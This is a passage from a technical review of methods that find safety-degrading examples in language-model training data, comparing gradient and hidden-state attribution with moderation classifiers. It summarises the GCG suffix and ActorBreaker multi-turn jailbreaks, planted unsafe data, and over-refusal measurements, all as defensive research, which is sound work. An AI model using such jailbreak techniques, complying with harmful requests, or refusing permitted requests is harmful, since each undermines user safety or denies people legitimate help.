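In the largest of these tests, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3's 939,343 examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. They computed the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B and then trained three other small models on SafeTulu: Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Olmo 2 1B. They also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each result is the average of three training runs.

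They compared SafeTulu with four alternatives:

- the full dataset
- the dataset with a random 20% removed
- the dataset without the 20% that an LLM judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated least safe on a scale from 0 to 5
- the dataset without the top 20% according to their own implementation of the gradient method with safe anchors from He and colleagues

Their main safety test was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends an optimised string to each harmful request. The string starts as 20 exclamation marks and changes over 500 steps. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR):

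| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| LLM judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Gradients with safe anchors | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for all four models. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, based on Qwen's ASR falling by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. ASR fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points for the small Llama and Olmo models.

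The 8B model's ASR fell by more in relative terms (40%), but by only 4.7 points, because the model was already much harder to attack. Removing examples at random lowered its ASR by 2 points, so the ranking can account for only about 2.7 points of the drop.

The other attack, ActorBreaker, uses an ordinary conversation. It begins with harmless questions about people, organisations or objects connected with the harmful request, then moves towards the request over several turns. If the model refuses a question, the attack rewords it. An attack counts as successful if any answer is unsafe.

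| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 43.0% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| Random removal | 41.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 43.7% |
| LLM judge | 39.7% | 41.7% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradients with safe anchors | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| SafeTulu | 36.3% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu again did best throughout, but its gains over the full dataset were only 3 to 7 points. For Qwen and the 8B model, the training runs varied enough that a difference this size could easily be due to chance. The agreement across all four models is more convincing than the result from any one model.

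The results also show that scores from one very small model can be useful for others, including a model of a different family with 13 times as many parameters. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that influence scores worked across models, though best on the model that produced them.

### What SafeTulu cost in capability and over-refusal

Reddy and colleagues ran six capability tests on each model, covering general knowledge, instruction following, coding, medicine and two kinds of maths. In the 24 comparisons with models trained on the full dataset, the largest loss was 1 percentage point. However, the three small models scored between 19% and 28% on the medical questions, which is close to chance, so those scores had little room to fall. The 8B model is a better test, and its score changes ranged from −1.0 to +2.3 points.

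Some of the apparent improvements have little to do with the filter. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% with the full dataset to 46.1% with SafeTulu, but removing examples at random raised it to 45.2%. Scores varied widely across the three runs on the full dataset, so a poor run may have pulled down their average.

Over-refusal gives a less favourable picture if random removal is the comparison:

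| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 65.3% | 70.9% | 49.5% | 68.6% |
| Random removal | 69.7% | 61.6% | 47.7% | 63.8% |
| SafeTulu | 65.1% | 67.1% | 51.1% | 66.5% |

Training on SafeTulu led to about as much over-refusal as training on the full dataset, but to more than random removal did in three of the four models. The differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. Still, part of the safety gain may have come from the models refusing somewhat more often in general.

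The filter also removed a lot of data meant to make models safer. It took 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two collections that teach models how to respond to harmful requests and jailbreaks. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. The LLM judge removed similar shares, 32.8% and 44.3%. A judge that reads both the prompt and the response may flag a refusal because the request was harmful, and a gradient method without safe anchors can make a similar mistake.

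### How much of Tulu 3 to remove

To see whether 20% was a good cut-off, Reddy and colleagues removed different shares of the data and retrained Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the GCG attack success rate:

| Share removed | LLM judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With gradients, the benefit grew until 20% of the examples were removed and had disappeared by 40%, while with the judge it had disappeared by 20%. The researchers conclude that gradients find more of the data that degrades safety, and that both methods eventually start to remove examples that support safety. The high removal rates for WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix fit this explanation.

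But the test did not include removing a random 40% of the examples, so some of the rise may come from having less data. The two methods were also close at 5% and 10%, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. Gradients had a clear advantage only at the 20% cut-off, and the test covered one small model and one attack. A developer with different data would need to repeat the test, ideally choosing the cut-off with one set of attacks and measuring the result with another.

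### OLMo 2: filtering preference pairs

SafeTulu reduces a general weakness, whereas Goodfire traced one specific fault, OLMo 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The model refused every time when asked to spread false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit. Across 120 requests of this kind from real users, with 100 responses to each, an average of 7.6% of responses were harmful.

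This behaviour arose unintentionally from the way OLMo 2's developers built its 378,341 preference pairs. They built the pairs automatically, using responses from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses to each prompt. The best became the accepted response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. When a harmful answer was accepted and a refusal was rejected, training on that pair taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

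Goodfire's researchers tested their hidden-state ranking against LESS and against an LLM judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. They removed the top pairs from each ranking and repeated the DPO training from the same starting model. The table gives the rate of harmful responses:

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
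|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Hidden states | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| LLM judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by hidden states cut the rate by 63%, from 7.6% to 2.9%. The reduction was 57% compared with removing the same number of pairs at random. The best method depended on the cut-off. Using the judge to remove only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, cut the rate by 54%, so the judge may be the better choice for a developer who wants to keep as much data as possible.

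The gradient method did much worse at 30,000 pairs than at 12,000. Goodfire suggests that gradients measure local effects and become noisy for examples that are less like the targets, but the experiments don't test this explanation. The random results range from 6.7% to 8.2%, so a difference of half a percentage point between methods could easily arise for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

Removing pairs did not measurably harm maths or instruction following. Over-refusal rose from 6.8% to 9.2% when pairs were removed by hidden-state ranking, but it also rose to 8.8% when they were removed at random.

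### OLMo 2: swapping labels and dropping sources

Instead of removing a pair that rewards harmful compliance, a developer can swap its labels, so that it teaches the model to refuse. The researchers swapped the same numbers of pairs as they had removed:

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
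| Hidden states | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| LLM judge | 6.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

Swapping the labels in the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by hidden states reduced harmful responses by 78%, to 1.7%. But swapping them in 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful responses, by 35%. Wrong labels may weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful behaviour. This would fit the drop in maths accuracy on GSM8K, from 72.5% to 68.2% with the hidden-state ranking and to 68.5% with random swaps. Over-refusal rose to about 11% in both cases.

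The results also vary across cut-offs. With 12,000 pairs, swapping by hidden states did worse than swapping at random. The 78% reduction holds for that model, but a developer should not expect swapping to beat removal at every cut-off.

A developer can swap labels only when an example has a pair of responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer would have to write a new response instead. This is straightforward for bomb-making instructions, which the developer can replace with a refusal, but a harmless maths answer has no obvious correction.

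The researchers also looked for the language models whose responses had done the most damage. For each of the 20 models, they calculated the share of its accepted responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. The best version scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 targets. It reduced harmful responses to 1.2%, which Goodfire reports as an 84% reduction, without lowering accuracy on GSM8K.

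This is the largest reduction, but it also required removing much more data. The four models (InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o) had written 92,622 of the accepted responses, so excluding them removed at least 24% of the pairs. The experiment did not compare this with removing four random sources or the same number of random pairs.

It is also unclear whether these four models contributed more to the harmful responses than others did. Only 1.4% of the accepted responses from InternLM-2.5-20B were in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. The LLM judge picked out four other models, and removing their pairs still reduced harmful responses to 3.0%.

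### What the flagged examples look like

Flagged examples in ordinary instruction data are much harder to interpret than the OLMo 2 pairs, where a reader can easily see that the wrong response is labeled as the better one.

When He and colleagues used illegal activities as the targets, 45 of the 100 Alpaca examples ranked highest by their gradients were requests for lists, and many others were requests for several steps or items. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began as lists. The gradients of list examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of harmful examples, compared with 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random examples. These values are all close to zero, so the direction that lists share with harmful answers is only a small part of their gradients.

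Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in SafeTulu by comparing the words in removed and retained examples within each subset. A ratio above 1 means that the filter removed examples with that feature more often than usual for the subset:

| Subset | Feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Error message from running Python code | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
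| PersonaHub | Problem using calculus or differential equations | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Code that can be run | 0.89 |
| PersonaMath | Algebra | 0.70 |
| WildChat | English | 1.46 |

In a typical NuminaMath case, the model tries to run some code, gets an error message and tries again. In the maths subsets, the filter also tended to remove short stories built around a series of simple calculations, such as dividing resources equally between five community centres.

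The researchers suggest that short, direct tasks may teach the model to comply immediately. This explanation fits the Python functions and the simple arithmetic, but not CodeAlpaca, where the filter more often removed general discussion and kept runnable code. The maths results also differ from those of He and colleagues. The filter removed less than 20% of all three maths subsets, so maths was slightly under-represented among the flagged examples.

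Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", with good reason. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so even with a ratio of 1.71, it kept roughly 87% of the examples with error messages. They propose removing only the NuminaMath examples with error messages, retraining, and checking whether the attack success rate falls. Anyone could run this test on the published data.

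## What attribution and moderation classifiers each catch

Developers usually screen training data with moderation classifiers, which don't need a target set and judge each text on its own. Attribution is worth the extra work only if it finds unsafe examples that classifiers miss, or if removing the examples it finds makes the model safer.

### How a moderation classifier decides

Many moderation classifiers are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, for example, is fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and WildGuard from Mistral 7B. The classifier reads a prompt and its response, then assigns a probability to the label "unsafe". It might give 0.97 to instructions for forging a prescription and 0.02 to a soup recipe, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the forgery instructions.

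WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. This helps it distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request. OpenAI's Moderation API covers 11 kinds of harm. Pan and colleagues ranked training data by the API's highest confidence across all 11.

Ranking by probability avoids choosing a cut-off, which is difficult when unsafe examples are rare. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 1% of 41,573 ordinary conversations, it raises about 416 false alarms, or more than four for each unsafe example if the data also contain 97 of those.

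A classifier's training labels limit what it can recognise. One trained on examples of violence, hate speech and self-harm is unlikely to flag a biography that calls a female doctor a nurse. This is why Pan and colleagues object to predefined categories. Covering a new kind of harm means collecting more labelled data and retraining the classifier.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

The objection about fixed categories largely doesn't apply to newer classifiers. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, checks text against a policy that the developer writes. An LLM judge with a written rubric works similarly. A developer whose model recommends dangerous doses could write "Flag any response that gives a dose without asking about age or other medicines", and reword the rule if it flagged too much.

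To use a moderation classifier, the developer has to describe the harm in a written policy, whereas attribution needs only examples of it. But the policy also specifies which features matter, which a set of examples does not.

A policy is less useful when the data contain little that anyone would call unsafe. Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with an LLM judge whose broad rubric gave a text 1 point out of 5 for casually mentioning a stressful topic and 2 for mild financial advice without a disclaimer. Even with this rubric, the judge removed almost the same share of very different collections: 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three maths collections, 15.5% of the programming tasks in CodeAlpaca and 15.7% of a collection of tasks about tables.

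This is probably because nearly all of these examples scored 0. Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random, so if too few examples scored above 0 to fill the 20% quota, a random draw filled the rest. The removal rates imply that only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0. This would also explain why the judge did better at the smaller cut-offs, where fewer of its removals were random.

### Finding planted unsafe responses

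Pan and colleagues compared classifiers with attribution by planting unsafe responses among 41,573 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a heavily filtered instruction dataset. In one test they added 97 from ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot messages, and in the other they added 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of model answers labeled for harmfulness.

The unsafe responses made up 0.23% of the data in the ToxicChat version and 0.16% in the XSTest version. Pan and colleagues give the share as below 0.025%, which does not match their counts. They also added safe responses to unsafe prompts, 127 in the ToxicChat version and 121 in the XSTest version, so a method had to do more than recognise harmful requests.

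They ran DABUF, their gradient method, with gradients from Llama 3 8B and from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the AUPRC and the number of unsafe responses among the 100 highest-ranked examples:

| Method | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat, found in top 100 | XSTest AUPRC | XSTest, found in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.117 | 16 | 0.118 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 33 | 0.825 | 57 |
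| WildGuard | 0.445 | 46 | 0.859 | 59 |
| GradSafe | 0.307 | 46 | 0.473 | 45 |
| DABUF, Llama 3 | 0.520 | 51 | 0.741 | 57 |
| DABUF, Gemma 2 | 0.491 | 52 | 0.641 | 53 |

DABUF did best on ToxicChat, although its top 100 contained only five or six more unsafe responses than WildGuard's. WildGuard did best on XSTest. Pan and colleagues say this is because the harm in XSTest is explicit and so resembles the data such classifiers are trained on. WildGuard's developers also published XSTest-Response, so the dataset may suit their classifier particularly well.

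The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between a classifier and attribution. On XSTest, the best classifier had an AUPRC more than seven times that of the worst. A developer who tried only the OpenAI service might wrongly conclude that classifiers can't find unsafe training examples.

### Did the targets count as hits?

DABUF's targets were training examples that reviewers had confirmed as unsafe. The reviewers only had to read fewer than 200 candidates from Llama Guard, but their review gave DABUF information that the classifiers did not have.

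It may also have inflated DABUF's results. A target is likely to rank highly because its own gradient is part of the target gradient. Pan and colleagues do not mention excluding the targets from the hits, and they calculate recall on ToxicChat as a share of all 97 unsafe responses. If all 30 default targets came from the 97 and ranked in the top 100, only 21 of the 51 hits with Llama 3 were new.

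That is the worst case. They also tried smaller target sets, with ten random samples of each size, and report that 20 targets were enough to beat Llama Guard and WildGuard on ToxicChat. But the same problem could affect those results. A fairer test would remove the targets from the ranking and measure how well each method finds the remaining unsafe responses.

### Retraining without the top 100

Pan and colleagues then removed each method's 100 highest-ranked examples and trained the models again. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on unsafe prompts that they had kept out of training:

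| Training data | Llama 3, ToxicChat | Llama 3, XSTest | Gemma 2, ToxicChat | Gemma 2, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3% | 50% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary conversations only | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 70% |
| Without OpenAI Moderation's top 100 | 96.7% | 25% | 90.0% | 45% |
| Without Llama Guard's top 100 | 90.0% | 50% | 90.0% | 30% |
| Without WildGuard's top 100 | 90.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 20% |
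| Without GradSafe's top 100 | 93.3% | 25% | 86.7% | 60% |
| Without DABUF's top 100 | 86.7% | 5% | 66.7% | 15% |

DABUF gave the lowest ASR of any filter in all four columns, including the XSTest columns, where WildGuard had found more of the unsafe responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that attribution finds the examples that contribute most to unsafe behaviour.

The test is too small to establish this. It used only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, so one answer changes the ASR by 3.3 or 5 percentage points, respectively. From left to right, DABUF led WildGuard by one, two, four and one answers.

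The results for Llama 3 on XSTest also suggest that chance played a large part. Llama Guard and DABUF each found 57 of the about 65 unsafe responses, so at least 48 of the responses they found must have been the same. Yet the ASR was 50% after filtering with Llama Guard and 5% after filtering with DABUF. The few unsafe responses that differed might have been unusually damaging, or the safe examples that each method removed might have mattered. But two training runs can also differ by chance, and Pan and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show by how much.

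Gemma 2 was much safer after training on data filtered by DABUF than after training on ordinary conversations alone, with an ASR on XSTest of 15% rather than 70%. The filtered data probably still contained most of the safe responses to unsafe prompts, which taught the model to refuse. The ordinary conversations contained no such responses.

### Gender bias

Searching for biased data is a better test of the objection to fixed categories, because a mislabelled biography contains nothing that a toxicity classifier would detect. Pan and colleagues trained models to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, using 10,000 ordinary examples and 150 biographies of female physicians with the occupation changed to "nurse". One of the 150 describes a Dr. Ho, who attended medical school and performs dermabrasion. They used the trained model's gender-biased answers to 50 prompts as the targets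 for attribution.

They compared DABUF with Ada3, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors according to its meaning. They did not run a moderation classifier because, they said, existing ones don't cover gender bias. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.015.

| Method | AUPRC | Mislabelled biographies in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada3 | 0.089 | 50 |
| DABUF, Llama 3 | 0.474 | 61 |
| DABUF, Gemma 2 | 0.530 | 67 |

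Ada3's AUPRC and its top-100 count can't both be right. Finding 50 of the 150 in the top 100 guarantees an AUPRC of at least 0.10, even if those 50 fill the bottom half of the top 100. DABUF still leads on both measures, but its lead is much smaller in the top 100 than in AUPRC.

To measure bias, Pan and colleagues gave the models biographies of physicians and compared how often they predicted "physician" for men and for women. The gap is the difference between the two rates, so a model that is right about 90% of the men and 74% of the women has a gap of 0.16. Llama 3 had a gap of 0.16 after training on the biased data, compared with 0.04 when trained without the mislabelled biographies. Removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.14, while removing Ada3's top 100 increased it to 0.28. For Gemma 2, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02 with DABUF and to 0.04 with Ada3.

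Pan and colleagues think Ada3 made Llama 3 worse because it removed safe and unsafe examples indiscriminately. Half of the 100 examples it ranked highest had no false label. If many of these were correctly labelled female physicians, removing them would have left the model with fewer examples to correct the bias.

The experiment shows that attribution can find unsafe data outside the usual moderation categories. It doesn't show that attribution is better than a classifier given a written policy. Someone who had seen the biased answers could write the policy "Flag any biography whose occupation label contradicts the text", and a capable language model using it would probably flag the Dr. Ho example.

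### Refusals that resemble harmful answers

*DATE-LM* tests more classifiers, and its attribution methods use targets from outside the training data, so a method can't raise its score by finding its own targets. Each training set combines 10,000 UltraChat conversations with 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak requests.

The benchmark has a homogeneous setting, in which all the other data are ordinary conversations, and a heterogeneous setting, which also includes between 66 and 121 safe responses to harmful requests. The heterogeneous setting is more realistic, since developers often add such responses to make a model safer. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over the three collections:

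| Method | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| AEGIS-Defensive | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradients (LESS), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradients (LESS), Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |

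Without refusals in the data, the hidden states of the 8B model beat every classifier. With refusals, the hidden states' AUPRC fell by about 0.40, while WildGuard's fell by 0.01. In the top 100 examples from the 1B Llama model in the heterogeneous setting, attribution methods wrongly selected many more safe responses than the best classifiers did.

The JailbreakBench results suggest that, on the two 1B models, plain gradient dot products and the two curvature methods were very good at finding harmful requests but no better than chance at telling compliance from refusal. The benchmark's heterogeneous version has 70 unsafe examples and 100 safe responses to harmful requests. A method that ranked all 170 above the ordinary conversations but couldn't tell which responses were unsafe would have an AUPRC of about 70 / 170 = 0.41. These methods scored between 0.369 and 0.396, compared with at least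 0.999 when the refusals were left out.

Safe anchors address this problem directly, but none of the attribution methods in *DATE-LM* uses them. The results are therefore a strong argument against ranking by similarity to harmful answers alone, but they don't show how well the best available attribution method would perform.

On ToxicChat, however, the hidden states of the two Llama models did better than WildGuard, with an AUPRC of about 0.60 even with refusals in the data, compared with 0.551. Pan and colleagues likewise found attribution ahead on ToxicChat but behind on XSTest. Targets from the same source may be especially helpful with real users' messages, which differ more from a classifier's training data.

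The gradient results also partly agree. LESS, the method DABUF builds on, scored 0.744 on XSTest with Llama 3.1 8B in the heterogeneous setting, almost the same as DABUF's 0.741. On ToxicChat it scored only 0.258, about half of DABUF's 0.520. If counting the targets as hits alone explained DABUF's higher score, one might expect a similar gap on XSTest. The experiments also differed in their models, training settings and amount of ordinary data, so the cause remains unclear.

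### Retraining in *DATE-LM*

The researchers also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and trained the models again, using only the homogeneous setting. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the ASR is the share that received the worst score, averaged over five sets of answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
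| Top 30, WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Top 30, GradSafe | 30.7% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Top 30, hidden states | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Top 30, LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS gave the lowest ASR of the four filters here and on both 1B models, so it came first in all nine comparisons. This is surprising because hidden states detected the unsafe examples far better on the 8B model. Their AUPRC was 0.989, so nearly all of their top 30 must have been unsafe. LESS probably removed fewer unsafe examples, but the ones it removed may have done more damage. Paulo and colleagues' test with bad advice also showed that better detection does not always lead to better filtering.

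However, some of the figures must be due to chance or to side effects of the training. On ToxicChat, all four filters gave a lower ASR than removing all 97 unsafe examples did, although each filter left at least 67 of them in place. On JailbreakBench, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by hidden states raised the ASR from 60% to 74%. Averaging over five sets of answers reduces chance variation in the answers but not the variation between training runs.

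LESS probably didn't come first nine times by luck alone, but it may have had an unfair advantage. The XSTest percentages are all multiples of 2, as they would be if the models had answered ten prompts five times each, and there were also ten XSTest targets. If the researchers tested the models on the target prompts, then attribution, unlike WildGuard, had searched specifically for training examples that affected the test prompts.

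*DATE-LM* reports no retraining results for the heterogeneous setting, where attribution would have removed some of the refusals. Removing them could make the model less safe.

### Data that look harmless

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* argues that standard filters such as Llama Guard are not designed to catch safety-degrading examples. This is very plausible, but the paper doesn't report running a classifier on such examples and uses Llama Guard only to judge the fine-tuned models' answers. The most direct evidence is still the test by Qi and colleagues, in which several moderation tools and a GPT-4 judge flagged none of their ten "obedient agent" examples.

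In the LARF experiments, fine-tuning Llama3.1 on the 1,000 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples reduced its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 requests from 13.25% to 0.25%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples raised it to 49.5%. A developer can't choose between the two sets using a classifier that labels both "safe".

Removing the highest-ranked examples helped less. The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked highest and fine-tuned on the rest. The table compares the ASR on DirectHarm4 with that of random selection:

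| Dataset | Llama3 | Llama3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Magicoder) | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| Maths (MetaMath) | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

Removing a fifth of the data lowered the ASR by 4 to 6 points on the programming data and hardly at all on the maths data. Most of the risk remained on most of these datasets. Scores on the programming, medical and maths tests stayed within 1 point of random selection.

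Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest for Llama3.1, 872 were in point-by-point form, compared with 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca as a whole. They were also about two and a half times as long as the average. A written policy might be able to capture such findings, since a classifier could easily follow the rule "Flag long lists".

But the rule would remove a lot of useful data, and it might not work elsewhere. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3 were often shorter than the ones they kept. The features that weaken refusals seem to depend on the dataset, the model and perhaps the scoring method, so a developer would first need attribution or retraining to find out which features to put in the policy.

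### Insecure code

Reddy and colleagues used Betley and colleagues' insecure-code data to test whether gradients could connect training data with a completely different kind of harm, in this case hostile answers to ordinary questions. An insecure example might give every user of a computer permission to change a file, but it contains no hostile text for a toxicity classifier to flag.

The researchers asked two models trained on the insecure code questions unrelated to programming. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to select the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored the insecure examples and an equal number of closely matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to those answers.

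After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.431 to 0.865 for the Mistral model and from 0.552 to 0.604 for the Qwen model. The connection is clear in the fine-tuned Mistral model but weak in Qwen.

Even the Mistral scores would be hard to use as a filter. If the scores of secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width, then at an ROC-AUC of 0.865, a cut-off that catches half of the insecure examples also flags about 6% of the secure ones. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 insecure ones, that cut-off would flag 50 insecure examples and about 590 secure ones, a precision of about 8%.

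The result also depended on which model computed the gradients. When the researchers used the Mistral model with Qwen's misaligned answers, the ROC-AUC was still 0.832. When they used the Qwen model with Mistral's answers, it fell to 0.247, which means secure code outranked insecure code about three times out of four and a developer filtering with that ranking would mostly remove good examples.

Reddy and colleagues did not run a classifier on the code. A general moderation classifier would probably do badly, because insecure code looks harmless unless you check it for security flaws. A language model given the policy "Flag code that introduces a security vulnerability" might do better than gradients. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that gradients can link insecure code to hostile answers, a connection a developer might not think to look for.

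### Matching the tool to the data

A developer can also combine classifiers and attribution, for example by using WildGuard to take refusals out of an attribution ranking before removing anything. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of data:

| Kind of unsafe data | Tool to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harm in familiar categories | WildGuard or Llama Guard | Both did well on XSTest and JailbreakBench |
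| Harm outside those categories that the developer can describe | Policy-reading classifier or LLM judge | The developer can change the policy without training a new classifier |
| Harmful messages from real users | Classifier, then attribution with confirmed examples | Attribution did slightly better on ToxicChat |
| Harmful answers mixed with refusals | WildGuard, or attribution with safe anchors | Plain similarity often confuses the two |
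| Biased labels | Attribution from the model's biased answers, or a written policy | Attribution found many of them, but nobody compared it with a policy |
| Insecure code | Language model with a security policy, untested here | Gradients gave a usable signal in only one of two models |
| Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals | Attribution with safe anchors, followed by retraining | The text itself contains nothing for a classifier to flag |

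## What each method costs to run

The compute needed to score a dataset depends mostly on the size of the scoring model, the amount of text, and whether the method needs a backward pass. A developer can estimate it beforehand.

### Counting operations

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A full backward pass takes about 4N more. Computing hidden states requires only the forward pass, while computing gradients requires both, for a total of about 6N operations per token. *DATE-LM* uses the same rule.

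Suppose a dataset has a million examples of 500 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total. The table compares scoring models with 8 billion (8B) and 0.6 billion parameters:

| Method | Scoring model | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 8B | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hidden states | 8B | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gradients | 8B | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hidden states | 0.6B | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gradients | 0.6B | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

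With models of the same size, gradients take three times as much compute as a classifier. But gradients from the 0.6B model take less than a quarter as much compute as the 8B classifier, so the size of the scoring model can matter more than the choice of method. A classifier with 2 billion parameters, such as ShieldGemma 2B, would need 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about the same as the 0.6B gradients.

An LLM judge takes more compute than a classifier of the same size because it also reads a rubric and writes an answer. A 500-token rubric doubles the text to process in this example, unless the software saves its work on the rubric and reuses it.

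Gradients take less compute with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as the forward pass, for a total of 4N. In a *DATE-LM* experiment on choosing fine-tuning data for an 8B model, scoring on one graphics processor (GPU) took close to 4 hours with hidden states and close to 9 hours with LoRA gradients. The measured ratio was about 2.25, compared with the ratio of 2 expected from the estimates of 2N for hidden states and 4N for LoRA gradients.

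### Stopping the backward pass early

The backward pass starts at the last layer, so a method that needs gradients only from the final blocks can stop after those. The forward pass must still run through the whole model. In a model with 32 equal blocks, computing gradients for only the last four takes an eighth of the operations in a full backward pass. The total falls from 6N to 2.5N operations per token, a 58% reduction.

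Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks for SimpleLoRIF after a test on maths data. They scored each test question by how similar its gradient was to that of the nearest training example, then measured how well this score predicted which questions the model would get right only after training. Two blocks gave a ROC-AUC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little.

Reading only part of each text saved time but might miss something in longer documents. A smaller scoring model lost too much quality, and changing the projection size made little difference to speed.

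The reported "91.53% speedup" from using four blocks could mean either that the running time fell by 91.5% or that the method processed 91.5% more examples per hour. The operation count alone can't explain a 91.5% drop in running time, because skipping the backward pass entirely would save only two-thirds of the operations. Using fewer layers also leaves fewer gradients to compress and takes less memory per example, which allowed larger batches, and these savings could account for the rest. Processing 91.5% more examples per hour would mean a 48% drop in running time, roughly in line with the operation count.

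It is also unclear whether four blocks are the best choice for safety. SimpleLoRIF's gradients leave out the middle layers, where LARF and the compliance-direction method both found their most useful hidden states. SafeTulu used only the last four blocks and did make models harder to attack, but Reddy and colleagues don't report a version that used all the blocks.

Hidden-state methods can save computation by not running the model's later layers. LARF uses layer 13 of the 32 in Llama3-8B, so its forward pass could stop there and skip about 60% of the work.

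### How small the scoring model can be

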